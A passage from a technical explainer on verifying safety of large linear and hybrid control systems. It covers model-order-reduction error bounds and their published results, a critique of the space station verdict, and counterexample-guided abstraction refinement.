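e1(t) = C e^(At) x0 − Cr e^(Ar t) xr0
```

Han and Krogh bound e1 by simulating both models from every corner of the set of starting states. This is enough because e1 depends linearly on x0, so its largest size over a polyhedron occurs at a corner. But a box in 100 dimensions has 2^100 corners. Tran and colleagues applied the method to a 48-state building model with 11 uncertain starting values, which required 2^11 simulations and took about 20 seconds. The method was still running after two hours on a model with 20 uncertain values, and it would have needed 2^270 simulations for a 270-state model of a component of the International Space Station.

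For a box, though, an engineer doesn't need the corners. Simulate the error once for each state, with that state starting at 1 and all the others at 0, and call the results g1(t) to gn(t). If state j can start anywhere within ρj of a central value cj, the largest possible error at time t is

```
|g1(t) c1 + … + gn(t) cn|  +  |g1(t)| ρ1 + … + |gn(t)| ρn
```

The space station model then takes 270 simulations. The starting sets in Tran and colleagues' linear benchmarks are all boxes, so this formula would have worked on all of them.

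Tran and colleagues use other bounds that avoid simulation. The quickest uses the fact that, in balanced coordinates, the length of the state vector never grows when there is no input. The initial-state error is therefore at most the length of the row (C, −Cr) times the length of the combined starting state (x0, xr0). The printed theorem squares the first length, but its proof supports only the unsquared length, so the printed bound is too small when that length is below 1. A slower method searches for the best quadratic function that limits the error and never increases over time. For a 28-state helicopter model cut to 20 states, this method reduced the bounds on the two outputs from 0.28 and 0.95 to 0.0072 and 0.018. It did not finish within two hours on the space station model.

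*Effective error estimation for model reduction with inhomogeneous initial conditions* (Liljegren-Sailer, 2022) computes the energy of the initial-state error exactly from the observability Gramian of the error system. The result holds for any initial state, whereas earlier bounds held only for states in a small set chosen before the reduction. If the Gramian is approximate, the formula includes a correction term proportional to the Gramian's error. Because the formula gives the error's energy rather than its peak, it is better suited to rejecting a poor reduced model than to proving that a limit holds at every moment.

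### Computing the bound after the reduction

An engineer computes an a posteriori bound from the reduced model once it exists. For a linear model, the engineer can cover every allowed input signal by simulating the error's impulse response, h_e, once for each input channel and integrating its absolute value. The earlier objection to relying on simulated trajectories doesn't apply, because a linear model's impulse response determines its response to every other input.

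Han and Krogh tried both kinds of bound on an electronic throttle control system for a car. The plant has seven states, and its outputs are the angle of the throttle and its angular velocity. A controller samples the outputs every 20 milliseconds and sets one of its two inputs to 1 or −1 according to the sign of an output. The throttle has to come within 0.05 of its target angle of 1 within 0.2 seconds, without ever exceeding 1.05. Han and Krogh reduced the plant by balanced truncation and found these error bounds:

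| Order | A priori bound | A posteriori, angle | A posteriori, angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0069 | 0.00000043 | 0.00000045 |
| 5 | 0.1116 | 0.00318 | 0.000302 |
| 4 | 0.7478 | 0.0478 | 0.00534 |

At order 5, the a posteriori error bound for the angle is 0.00318, which is 35 times smaller than the a priori bound of 0.1116. This is partly because the a posteriori bound only has to cover 0.2 seconds. The a priori bound is too large to prove that the angle is within 0.05 of the target, but the a posteriori bound uses only a small part of that tolerance. Han and Krogh used the order-5 model to verify both the rise time and the limit on overshoot.

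The order-4 model failed for a different reason. By the fourth sample, its reach set contained both positive and negative values of the output that decides the switching, so the analysis could not determine which way the controller would switch. The full-order model switches only one way. An error bound assumes that both models receive the same input, so it no longer applies once the controller might send them different inputs. Han and Krogh therefore rejected the order-4 model. When a controller switches, the error must be small relative to both the distance to the switching threshold and the distance to the unsafe region.

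Tran and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on larger models. These are some of their results for the part of the error caused by the input:

| Model | Full order | Reduced order | A priori bound | Simulated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial differential equation | 84 | 6 | 0.0000055 | 0.00000035 |
| Building | 48 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.00025 |
| Space station component | 270 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.000024 to 0.00009 |
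| Large test model | 1,006 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The a priori figures come from the formula with c = 2, so the correct ones are probably twice as large. The difference hardly matters for the first model, whose Hankel singular values fall off so fast that either bound is negligible, or for the last, whose output is allowed to reach 45. For the space station component, the a priori bound is too large to exclude anything of interest, since it is 1.7 and one of the outputs has to stay within 0.0005 of zero. Tran and colleagues instead used the simulated bound, which together with the initial-state error gave 0.0003 for that output.

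The building is a harder case because the initial state contributes far more to the error bound than the input does. The simulated input error is only 0.00025, but the best initial-state bound that Tran and colleagues obtained without simulating the corners was 0.011. The output is unsafe from 0.008 upwards, so the total error bound is larger than the distance from zero to the limit. Simulating all the corners, as Han and Krogh do, reduced the total to 0.0058.

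A simulated bound is subject to numerical errors, and if these make the computed integral slightly too small, the safety check is no longer sound. Tran and colleagues suggest assuming that the simulation is accurate to within some percentage and enlarging the bound by that percentage. The proof then depends on the percentage being right. In their results for one output of the space station component, the simulated bound rises from 0.000056 with 10 states to 0.001 with 25. Adding states doesn't always reduce the error, so both figures may be correct, but an 18-fold increase could also be a numerical fault. I would want to see such a calculation repeated with a finer time step before relying on it.

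### An error bound that follows the prediction

The bounds so far assume the worst-case input. When a controller plans its own inputs, they are known in advance, so the bound can be tighter. Köhler and colleagues use this in model predictive control, where a controller chooses its inputs by optimising a predicted trajectory. They solve one extra equation alongside the reduced model, and its solution bounds the error at each moment of that trajectory.

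They start from the difference between the full state and its reconstruction from the reduced state, e = x − V xr, where the matrix V maps a reduced state back to a full one and Wᵀ maps a full state to a reduced one. Without outside disturbances, this difference follows

```
e' = A e + d,    d = (I − V Wᵀ)(A V xr + B u)
```

The term d is the part of the motion that the reduced model has no variables to represent. For balanced truncation, it equals the term h = A21 xr + B2 u in the proof of the error bound. It depends only on the reduced state and the input, so the controller can calculate it without simulating the full-order model.

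Tracking e itself would take as many variables as the full-order model has. Köhler and colleagues therefore track a single number. Let s stack the disturbance, the reduced state and the input into one vector. Before the controller runs, an optimisation finds a matrix M and constants λ and γ such that the quantity q = eᵀMe satisfies

```
q'  ≤  −λ q + γ |s|²     and     |y − yr|²  ≤  λ γ q
```

The controller then solves the corresponding equation for a number δ that starts at the same value as q:

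```
δ' = −λ δ + γ |s|²,      |y − yr|  ≤  √(λ γ δ)
```

Whenever q equals δ, q grows no faster than δ, so δ stays at or above q and the error bound holds at every moment. The bound settles at γ|s| if |s| stays constant, and decays to zero if s falls to zero. The optimisation makes γ as small as it can. Earlier equations of this kind used unoptimised constants, such as the plant's slowest decay rate.

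This bound is still loose because it depends only on the size of s. Reduced models usually keep the slow dynamics, so a rapidly changing input causes a much larger error than a slow one of the same size. Köhler and colleagues therefore pass s through a high-pass filter, which removes constant signals and lets rapid changes through, and use the filtered signal in the equation for δ. They repeat the optimisation with the filter included, so a badly chosen filter can loosen the bound or leave the optimisation with no solution, but cannot make the bound invalid.

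With such a filter, the bound decays to zero when the plant settles. This bound is valid only if the reduced model settles at exactly the same value as the full model under a constant input. Plain balanced truncation generally doesn't achieve that, as the three-state example showed, so the filter and the reduction method must be compatible.

The test case is a chain of 50 masses joined by springs and dampers, which has 100 states. The controller pushes on the last mass and must keep the first mass's position at or below 1. Köhler and colleagues cut the model to 8 states, using a crude two-state model of the whole chain and the six slowest modes of vibration. They first ran a controller that did not account for the reduction error. Its planned trajectory stayed within the limit in the reduced model, but when they applied the same inputs to the full-order model, the first mass went past 1.

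They then added the error bound and set the target mass to exactly 1, the edge of the allowed range. The full-order trajectory stayed inside both the predicted band and the allowed range, and converged to the target. The plan was also better suited to the reduced model, because the optimisation penalises a large error bound and so favours smooth inputs for which the reduced model is accurate. Finding the constants took 206 seconds on a laptop, and computing a plan for the next 300 seconds took about 0.7 seconds.

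Köhler and colleagues compared their bound with two earlier ones. One was a uniform bound that assumes the worst input throughout, and the other came from an equation for δ with unoptimised constants. The new bound was roughly four orders of magnitude smaller. Both earlier bounds and the unfiltered new bound were far larger than the allowed range of positions, so only the filtered bound could have supported a safety proof in this example.

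The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it uses the trajectory that the new controller planned, and that controller searched for a trajectory on which its own bound was small. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap of four orders of magnitude, but the result is for one plant and one trajectory. Köhler and colleagues also chose the filter's frequency and scaling by hand.

The guarantee assumes that the plant is stable without a controller and that its matrices and starting state are known exactly. The controller plans once over a finite horizon and doesn't correct the plan as measurements come in, although Köhler and colleagues expect that existing techniques would allow replanning. The theory allows for bounded disturbances, but the example has none. The theorem covers continuous time, while the implementation advances in 2-second steps, so the behaviour between steps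 needs a separate argument.

Much of the improvement comes from knowing the input in advance. A safety check that has to cover every possible weather pattern has no planned input, so it would have to assume the worst s at each moment. For a linear plant with one bounded input, the integral of |he| already gives that worst case exactly.

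## Checking safety on the reduced model

Once an engineer has bounded the peak error, they can answer many questions about the full-order model using only the reduced-order model. If no output of the reduced-order model comes within the error bound of the unsafe region, no output of the full-order model can enter that region.

### The procedure

1. Compute the set of outputs that the reduced model can reach within the time horizon, for all allowed inputs and starting states.
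2. Bound the peak error of each output over the same horizon, inputs and starting states. Call the bounds δ1 to δp.
3. Shrink the safe region by these bounds. Also make a second copy of the safe region and enlarge it by the same bounds.
4. Return "safe" if the reach set lies inside the shrunken region. Return "unsafe" if the reduced model can reach a point outside the enlarged region. Otherwise return "inconclusive".

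Enlarging the reach set gives the same "safe" verdict as shrinking the safe region. Shrinking the region is often more convenient because an unmodified reachability tool can then check the small model against a stricter limit.

An over-approximation cannot prove that a system is unsafe. To prove that, the engineer needs either one concrete run of the reduced model that goes far enough outside the safe region, or an inner approximation, which is a set containing only reachable points. Tran and colleagues used SpaceEx, a tool that computes only over-approximations, so they could not prove a system unsafe.

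### Tightened limits for a polytope

Safe regions are often polytopes, meaning that the outputs have to satisfy several linear inequalities at once. Write the i-th inequality as

```
ai1 y1 + … + aip yp  ≤  bi
```

Each output of the full-order model equals the reduced model's output plus an error, yj = yrj + ej, with |ej| ≤ δj. The errors therefore change the left-hand side by at most

```
Δi  =  |ai1| δ1 + … + |aip| δp
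```

and the two tests on the reduced model become

```
safe:     ai1 yr1 + … + aip yrp  ≤  bi − Δi     for every i, at all times
unsafe:   ai1 yr1 + … + aip yrp  >  bi + Δi     for some i, at some time
```

One of the limits for Tran and colleagues' space station model is 945 y1 + 326 y2 ≤ 0.95, and their error bounds for the two outputs are 0.00044 and 0.00028. Multiplying each bound by its coefficient gives Δ = 0.42 + 0.09 = 0.51, so the same sum in the reduced model has to stay below 0.44 instead of 0.95.

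The formula assumes that all the errors reach their largest values at the same moment and with the worst signs. An engineer can avoid this assumption by treating the left-hand side as an extra output and bounding its error directly. The resulting bound is never larger than Δi, and for a linear model it takes little extra work, because the simulations that give the errors of the separate outputs also give the error of any combination of them.

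The same reasoning works for ellipses. Tran and colleagues check a pair of synchronised motors whose unsafe region is

```
178 (y1 − 0.325)² + 625 (y2 − 0.16)²  ≤  1
```

together with its mirror image. They cut the model from eight states to five, with error bounds of about 0.023 and 0.019, and the 1 on the right becomes 1.57². The reduced model stays outside the larger ellipses, so they conclude that the motors are safe. These motors reverse direction at fixed times, so both models always switch together, unlike in Han and Krogh's throttle example. The state also returns to a known set at each switch, which keeps errors from building up.

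### Approximate bisimulation

In computer science, a related concept justifies the same step. Girard and Pappas developed approximate bisimulation in the 2000s for comparing systems whose outputs are real numbers and so rarely match exactly. As Tran and colleagues restate it, a relation between the states of two systems is an approximate bisimulation of precision δ if three things hold for every related pair:

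1. The two outputs differ by at most δ.
2. Whatever the full-order model does next, the reduced model has a response that keeps the two states related.
3. Whatever the reduced model does next, the full-order model has such a response.

Suppose every allowed starting state of the full-order model is related to one of the reduced model's. By condition 2, every run of the full-order model has a partner run in the reduced model, and by condition 1 their outputs never differ by more than δ. If the full-order model could enter the unsafe region, its partner would come within δ of it. A reduced model that keeps further away than δ therefore proves that the full-order model is safe. Condition 3 is needed only for the verdict "unsafe". If a run of the reduced model goes more than δ outside the safe region, some run of the full-order model leaves the safe region too. (Tran and colleagues misprint this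 part, so that coming within δ of the safe region counts as unsafe.)

A peak error bound that holds at all times gives such a relation directly. Two states count as related if the two models can reach them at the same moment, under the same input, from matching starting states. Their outputs then differ by no more than the bound, and applying the same input to both models leads to states that are also related.

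Approximate bisimulation is more general, since the matching system may use a different input, and the method of Girard and Pappas also works for unstable plants. But it measures the total distance between the outputs, which can make the safety check stricter than necessary. For the space station, the three separate error bounds are 0.00044, 0.00028 and 0.0003, and the total distance is 0.0006. One output has to stay within 0.0005 of zero. Subtracting its own error bound of 0.0003 leaves a limit of 0.0002 for the reduced model, but the total distance is larger than the original limit, so no allowed range would remain.

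Tran and colleagues also ran MATISSE, a toolbox that implements the method. For the 28-state helicopter model cut to 10 states, MATISSE gave an error bound of 160, while their own bounds were 0.03 and 0.053. They attribute the large bound to badly conditioned matrices in the optimisation. MATISSE did better on a model of a partial differential equation cut from 84 states to six, where the bounds were 0.1 and 0.033.

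### Verdicts for the three-state example

As an example of the procedure, suppose the model with Hankel singular values 1, 0.1 and 0.01 has an input between −1 and 1, and both models start at zero. The integral of the error's impulse response is just under 0.1 for the order-2 model. The peak error is at most 0.7 for the order-1 model.

The impulse responses of all three models are positive at all times, so a constant input of 1 gives the largest output. This is the settled value from earlier, which is 2.00 for order 1, 2.20 for order 2 and 2.22 for the full-order model. The table lists the largest output each check must allow for and the resulting verdict.

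| Upper limit | Order 1, error ignored | Order 1 | Order 2 | Full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.0, safe | 2.7, inconclusive | 2.3, inconclusive | 2.22, unsafe |
| 2.5 | 2.0, safe | 2.7, inconclusive | 2.3, safe | 2.22, safe |

With a limit of 2.1, including the error bound prevents the false "safe" verdict but leaves the result inconclusive. With a limit of 2.5, the order-1 model is too crude to prove safety, but the order-2 model is accurate enough.

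Although the check with the order-2 model was inconclusive for the limit of 2.1, an engineer can still prove the full-order model unsafe. The proof needs only one bad input, so the engineer can use an error bound for that input alone. Under a constant input, the settled outputs of the two models differ by at most the H-infinity error, which is 0.02. The full-order model therefore settles at 2.18 or higher, above the limit.

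The order-1 check allows for outputs up to 2.7, although the true maximum is 2.22. It overestimates because it adds the largest output to the largest error, and no single input produces both. A constant input produces the largest output, while the largest error needs an input that switches sign.

### Results on larger models

Tran and colleagues tried the method on seven models with 8 to 1,006 states. They reduced each one by balanced truncation, computed error bounds and gave the reduced model to SpaceEx, with a 20-second time horizon and a two-hour computation limit. These are their computing times for the six models without switching. The times for the reduced models include the time spent reducing the model and computing the error bound.

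| Model | Full order | Time, full model | Reduced order | Time, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 8 | 27 s | 4 | 18 s |
| Helicopter | 28 | 287 s | 10 | 81 s |
| Building | 48 | 893 s | 6 | 44 s |
| Partial differential equation | 84 | over 2 hours | 6 | 402 s |
| Space station component | 270 | over 2 hours | 10 | 85 s |
| Large test model | 1,006 | over 2 hours | 10 | 83 s |

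The large test model took 143 seconds with 20 states. For the partial differential equation, computing the error bound took 370 of the 402 seconds, so computing the small reach set took much less time.

A short computing time doesn't mean that the check succeeded. Tran and colleagues describe a complete check with a verdict for only two of the seven systems, the synchronised motors and the space station. The building's 44 seconds are for a reduced model with an error bound of 0.012, which is larger than the limit of 0.008. To prove the building safe, the reduced output would have to stay below −0.004 throughout. That is hardly possible for a building that starts almost at rest, so the check would almost certainly be inconclusive.

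When a check is inconclusive, Tran and colleagues add a state to the reduced model and check again. They start at an order the user picks and stop at the first order at which the check is conclusive. They call this a semi-algorithm because it may never stop. It also relies on the error bound shrinking as the order rises, and the simulated bounds for the space station did not always shrink. Other methods use the failed check to decide what to refine.

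### Does the space station verdict hold?

The space station component is the most impressive of these results. The a priori bound of 1.7 is far too large to use, so the verdict relies on a theoretical bound for the error from the starting state and a simulated bound for the error from the input. For the output that must stay within 0.0005 of zero, the two bounds are 0.00021 and 0.00009, respectively.

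Tran and colleagues don't seem to have added the percentage they recommend for numerical errors, because their totals are just the rounded sums of the two parts.

The 0.00021 comes from their theorem, which contains the mistaken square. If they computed the figure with the printed formula, the correct bound is 0.00021 divided by the length of the row (C, −Cr). If that length is below about 0.51, the total error bound would exceed 0.0005 and the check could prove nothing.

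The simulated part also looks too small, judging by the a priori bounds in the same paper. These fall from 1.7 at order 10 to 0.47 at order 25, so states 11 to 25 account for 1.23. Their weights in the formula add up to 1,050, so σ11 is at least 1.23/1,050, or about 0.001. No order-10 model can have an H-infinity error smaller than σ11. Since there are three outputs, at least one has a peak error of 0.0006 or more for inputs of size 1 and unlimited time, but the largest simulated bound is 0.00009. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the check covers only 20 seconds and one of the inputs never exceeds 0.1, but a gap this large is a reason to repeat the simulation.

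Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues later analysed the full 270-state model in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations*, with the inputs free to vary within their ranges. Their program proved in 191 seconds that the output can leave the range of ±0.0005. Althoff, Forets and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, give the same starting states, input ranges and time horizon as the 2016 study, and list the limit as violated for varying inputs. The verdict "safe" was therefore wrong for the class of inputs that Tran and colleagues set out to cover. Either the true reduction error was larger than 0.0003 or the reach set of the reduced model left out some allowed inputs, but the published figures don't show which.

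The limit holds if the inputs are uncertain but constant. *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) reports that the benchmarks' creators said they chose the limits after a finite number of simulations with constant inputs.

The output of the 1,006-state model must stay below 45. It does so under every constant input between −1 and 1, but an input that varies within this range can push it far above the limit, so the model is unsafe when inputs can vary. Its impulse response, which follows from the published matrices, contains the term 200 e^(−t) cos(100t). An input that switches between 1 and −1 in step with this cosine makes every contribution from the term positive. Since the absolute value of a cosine averages 2/π, the output climbs to about 200 × 2/π = 127, and the other terms change this by only a few units.

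Tightening limits by an error bound is still a sound step. The station's verdict failed because of what went into it. Someone judging such a proof should ask which class of inputs it covers and where each term in the error bound comes from, and should check at least one verdict on the full model if any tool can handle it.

### Checking the full model directly

Tools can now handle full linear models of this size easily. Tran, Nguyen and Johnson (2017), in *Large-Scale Linear Systems from Order-Reduction*, published nine models as a challenge, and SpaceEx ran for more than two hours on seven of them. They suspected that better settings might help, and for the space station they were right. Wetzlinger and colleagues cite 2021 competition results in which SpaceEx took 49 seconds on the full model with varying inputs, less than the 85 seconds it had taken on the reduced model in 2016. By 2023,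 CORA and JuliaReach took about 1 and 6 seconds. *ARCH-COMP24 Linear Dynamics* (Althoff et al., 2024) reports that the organisers dropped the model a year later.

Bak and Duggirala made much of the early progress by simulating one run per state variable and combining the results, the same shortcut that gives the initial-state error for a box. Their program then solves a small optimisation problem at each time step to check whether any allowed combination is unsafe. If one is, the solution gives the starting state that leads to it. With this method they showed that a 348-state model of a beam violates its original limit even under constant inputs, which the simulations used to set the limit had missed. Simulating every corner of the set of starting states would have taken at least nine million years. *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (Bak and Duggirala,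 2017) extended the method to inputs that change at every time step and analysed a model with more than 10,000 states.

But their programs check only separate moments and can miss what happens in between. One of them, using a step of 0.1 seconds, passed a building model that exceeds a limit after 0.07 seconds. A proof for continuous time must also cover the time between steps.

Wetzlinger and colleagues do this and can also prove a model unsafe. Their algorithm computes an outer set that is guaranteed to lie within a distance ε of the true reach set. Shrinking that set by ε gives an inner approximation. The model is safe if the outer set avoids the unsafe region, and unsafe if the inner set touches it. Otherwise, the algorithm reduces ε and repeats the calculation. The user doesn't have to choose a time step or any other setting.

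The 2026 competition results of Althoff and colleagues give a good idea of the current scale:

| Full model | States | Inputs | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2,000 | 1, varying | 68 s | 869 s |
| Random model | 100 | 5, varying | 37 s | 779 s |
| Random model | 5,000 | 5, varying | 27 s | not solved |
| Heat flow | 125,000 | none | 1,193 s | not solved |

The random models are probably the best guide to what an ordinary user can expect. The organisers generate them on the competition server, so developers cannot tune their tools to them, and place the unsafe sets close to the reach set. Althoff et al. (2025) had already made this category harder the year before, in *ARCH-COMP25 Linear Dynamics*. But the models are easy in one respect, because their eigenvalues have real parts between −5 and −1. All their motions therefore die out at similar rates, whereas a building or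 a spacecraft combines very fast and very slow ones.

As recently as 2017, *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* stated that even the most efficient algorithms became too slow for practical use beyond 1,000 states with varying inputs. Tools have improved greatly since then, partly because they now reduce models internally. For its largest models, CORA computes the reach set in a Krylov subspace, a space with few dimensions that captures the dominant motion. The tool builds the reduced model and bounds its error, so the engineer no longer has to do either by hand. This approach also suits plants with many outputs, such as a power network in which every voltage has to stay within limits, because balanced truncation can discard little from them.

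Reducing the model first is easier to justify when designing a controller than when checking one, because design takes much more computation. In *Guaranteed control of switched control systems using model order reduction*, Le Coënt, de Vuyst and colleagues (2015) search for short input sequences that bring the plant back to a target region. If no sequence works for a whole box of states, their algorithm halves the box along every axis, which produces 2^n smaller boxes for n state variables. They find this impractical with about 15 or more state variables.

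Le Coënt and colleagues search for input sequences on the reduced model and apply them to the full-order model. To keep the full-order output inside a safe set, they shrink the set by the error bound and require the reduced model's output to stay inside the smaller set. They need another bound if the controller chooses each new sequence based on the plant's actual state, because that state, converted to reduced coordinates, may lie outside the region the search covered.

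## Refining the simplified model when the check fails

When a check on a reduced linear model is inconclusive, the engineer can keep more states and try again. This changes the whole model, even if the check failed because of one small detail. Computer scientists who verify chips and programs use a more targeted method. They take the run that seemed to reach the unsafe region and check whether the original system can do the same. If it can't, they add enough detail to the simplified model to rule that run out.

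The method takes its name from *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000). Their longer article, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), contains the proofs.

### Merging states

The original here is a finite set of states with transitions between them. In a chip, for example, a state is one setting of all the memory bits, and each tick of the clock causes a transition. A chip with 500 bits can have 2^500 states, far too many to list. The method therefore groups states into clusters and treats each cluster as a single state of a smaller model. Write h(s) for the cluster that contains the state s. The smaller model follows three rules:

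- A cluster is a starting cluster if at least one of its members is a starting state.
- Cluster A has a transition to cluster B if at least one member of A has a transition to a member of B.
- A cluster is bad if at least one of its members is bad.

This is an existential abstraction, because a merged state has a transition if at least one of its members does. The smaller model can do everything the original can, and usually more. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one state, "go", gives that state a transition to itself, since green leads to yellow. The simplified light could then stay on "go" forever, which the real light never does.

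### Why a "safe" verdict carries over

Suppose the original can reach a bad state. Then it has a run s0, s1, …, sm that begins in a starting state and ends in a bad one. Replace each state by its cluster:

```
h(s0) → h(s1) → … → h(sm)
```

By the three rules, h(s0) is a starting cluster, each cluster has a transition to the next, and h(sm) is bad. The abstraction therefore has a path from a starting cluster to a bad one. So if the abstraction has no such path, the original has no such run and is safe.

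The argument needs no error bound, and it still works if the abstraction has more transitions than the rules require, which helps when the exact transitions are hard to compute.

Not every path through the abstraction matches a run of the original. A path may enter a cluster at one member and leave it from another when the original has no way to get from the first to the second. A counterexample that no run of the original follows is called spurious.

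### The loop

1. Abstract: choose some initial clusters and build the abstraction.
2. Check: search the abstraction for a path from a starting cluster to a bad one. If there is none, return "safe".
3. Replay: let the path be C0, C1, …, Cm. Let R0 be the starting states in C0, and let each later Rk be the states in Ck that the original can reach in one step from R(k−1). If none of these sets is empty and Rm contains a bad state, return "unsafe".
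4. Split: if some Rk is empty, the path is spurious. Divide the cluster C(k−1) so that the states in R(k−1) are separated from the states that have a transition into Ck. Then go back to step 2.

The split is always possible because no state belongs to both groups. Clarke and colleagues call the states in R(k−1) dead-end states, since the replay reaches them and can't continue. They also keep bad and harmless states in separate clusters, so a replay that gets to the end always shows a real violation.

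### A five-state example

Take a system with these transitions, where 1 is the starting state and 5 is the bad one:

```
1 → 2,    2 → 3,    3 → 3,    4 → 5
```

The system is safe, because it goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and stays there. Now merge 3 and 4 into a cluster M:

```
1 → 2,    2 → M,    M → M,    M → 5
```

The check finds the path 1, 2, M, 5. Replaying it on the original gives

```
R0 = {1},    R1 = {2},    R2 = {3},    R3 = ∅
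```

The last set is empty because the only transition from 3 leads back to 3, so the path is spurious. The path enters M at state 3 and leaves from state 4, so the loop splits M into 3 and 4. State 4 still leads to 5, but nothing leads to 4. The next check finds no path from 1 to 5 and returns "safe".

Here the split restores the original, so the abstraction does not reduce the model. The clusters {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5} would have been a better choice, because they are enough to prove safety with three states.

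A spurious counterexample doesn't show that the system is safe. If the original also had a transition from 3 to 4, the path 1, 2, M, 5 would still be spurious, because the original couldn't get from 3 to 5 in one step. But after the split, the check would find the path 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the replay would confirm that this violation is real.

The choice of split affects the size of the abstraction. Clarke and colleagues' tool first groups the variables that appear together in the program's conditions. Each cluster of states combines a set of values for each group, so the tool has to separate states by dividing these sets. In one example, they show that a cluster of nine states can be split into six clusters or into only four. They prove that finding the smallest split is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Their tool instead uses a fast rule that separates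 the dead-end states from all the others.

### When the loop ends

The loop always ends on a finite system because each round splits at least one cluster. A system with n states allows at most n − 1 rounds of splitting, after which every cluster is a single state and every counterexample is real.

For a chip with 2^500 states this guarantee is of no practical use, so the method is useful only if it stops much earlier, which it often does. Clarke and colleagues tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit memory elements, which two existing programs had failed to verify. Their tool abstracted 144 of about 350 variables and found a subtle error in the design after three refinements. On another industrial design, the total checking time fell from 617 seconds to 15.

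A continuous system has infinitely many states, so the splitting can go on forever. In *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues (2003) extend the loop to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. They note that the loop isn't guaranteed to terminate, because there may be no finite abstraction that settles the question.

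They illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter, which has infinitely many states but no continuous motion. The puzzle starts with the string MI and asks whether certain rules can ever produce MU. The rules allow adding a U after a final I, doubling everything after the M, replacing III with U, and deleting UU. A loop that computes the exact successors of each cluster never finishes. It does finish, after one refinement, if we track only the number of I's modulo 3. This number starts at 1, doubling turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 1, and the other rules leave it unchanged. It is therefore never 0, so the rules can't produce MU, which has no I's. More accurate successor sets don't always help, and in this case a person had to come up with the idea of counting modulo 3.

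For hybrid systems, tools usually have to replay a path with over-approximated sets of states. A "safe" verdict remains sound, but the replay may fail to refute a spurious counterexample, and the loop then stops without an answer. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues argue that if the sets are tight, such a failure points to a very slim safety margin, and that redesigning the system may be better than continuing the analysis. This seems right, but if the sets are loose, the replay can also fail on a system with plenty of margin.

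The replay also takes a lot of computation. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues reduce this by trying a quick test before a slow one. In their example, a controller steers a car along a road next to a canal. In the first counterexample, the car goes from the road to the left border and then into the canal. A slow computation finds which states on the border the car can reach, and a quick optimisation then shows that no trajectory from those states reaches the canal. The tool deletes only the transition from the border to the canal. Fehnker, Clarke and colleagues, in *Refining abstractions of hybrid systems using counterexample fragments*, save more work by testing only part of a counterexample, since a path is impossible if any part of it is.

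### Results on hybrid systems

Prabhakar, Duggirala and colleagues (2013), in *Hybrid Automata-based CEGAR for Rectangular Hybrid Systems*, measured how much the loop saves. In their systems, each variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval that depends on the current mode. A robot crossing a grid, for example, has one mode per square. Their tool, Hare, simplifies such a system by merging modes, dropping variables and rounding constants. By default, it starts with three modes and no variables. Hare uses an older tool, HyTech, for every check, so the researchers could compare Hare with running HyTech directly on the original system.

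| System | Modes | Modes after refinement | Rounds | Hare | HyTech alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 6 | 4 | 0.80 s | 0.16 s |
| One robot, 15 × 15 grid | 225 | 6 | 4 | 1.25 s | 0.27 s |
| Two robots, 14 × 14 grid | 38,416 | under 100 | 5 | 7.12 s | 346.83 s |
| Air traffic, 4 aircraft | 10,000 | 2,500 | 5 | 63.98 s | 76.63 s |
| Mutual exclusion, 4 processes | 256 | 144 | 4 | 50.48 s | 78.23 s |

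For the single robot on the small grid, Hare found an abstraction with six modes instead of 100 but took five times as long as the direct check, spending 0.64 of its 0.80 seconds replaying counterexamples. Adding a second robot squares the number of modes in the original model, and in that case Hare was almost 50 times faster than the direct check. The gain was modest for the air traffic system, where checking the abstractions still took considerable time, and for mutual exclusion, where more than half the modes remained. Hare also proved a variant of a bouncing ball safe in 0.08 seconds by dropping one of its two variables, while HyTech never finished.

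The method of Prabhakar and colleagues always ends if each variable gets a new value whenever its range of rates changes. Without this condition, it is certain to end only if the system is unsafe.

A more recent test is less encouraging. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, lay a grid over a continuous system and use its cells as clusters. One of their examples is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. A small neural network drives the car, and the property to prove is that it eventually reaches the top. Refinement increased the number of cells from 400 to about 6,500. Among cells from which the car does reach the top, the share that the check could prove rose from 8.1% to 43.0%. Building the abstraction took 77 minutes.

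In the same paper, a uniform grid of 10,000 cells reached 83.6% and took 0.18 seconds to build. The percentages count cells rather than area, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the uniform grid took far less time. This is probably partly because of the property being checked. Proving that the car reaches the top from every starting point requires an abstraction that is accurate almost everywhere, and building such a fine grid one counterexample at a time is slow.

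On a steered vehicle with three state variables, refinement lowered the share of proved cells from 9.4% to 4.5%. Peper and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to cells with transitions to themselves, which let the abstraction stay in the same cell forever. The share may have dropped only because splitting unproved cells increases their number.

### Distance and containment

Order reduction and refinement both replace a large model with a smaller one, but with different guarantees. Order reduction guarantees that the two models' outputs differ by at most δ for every allowed input. Refinement guarantees that every run of the original is also a run of the abstraction. The abstraction may have other runs too, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much they differ from the original's.

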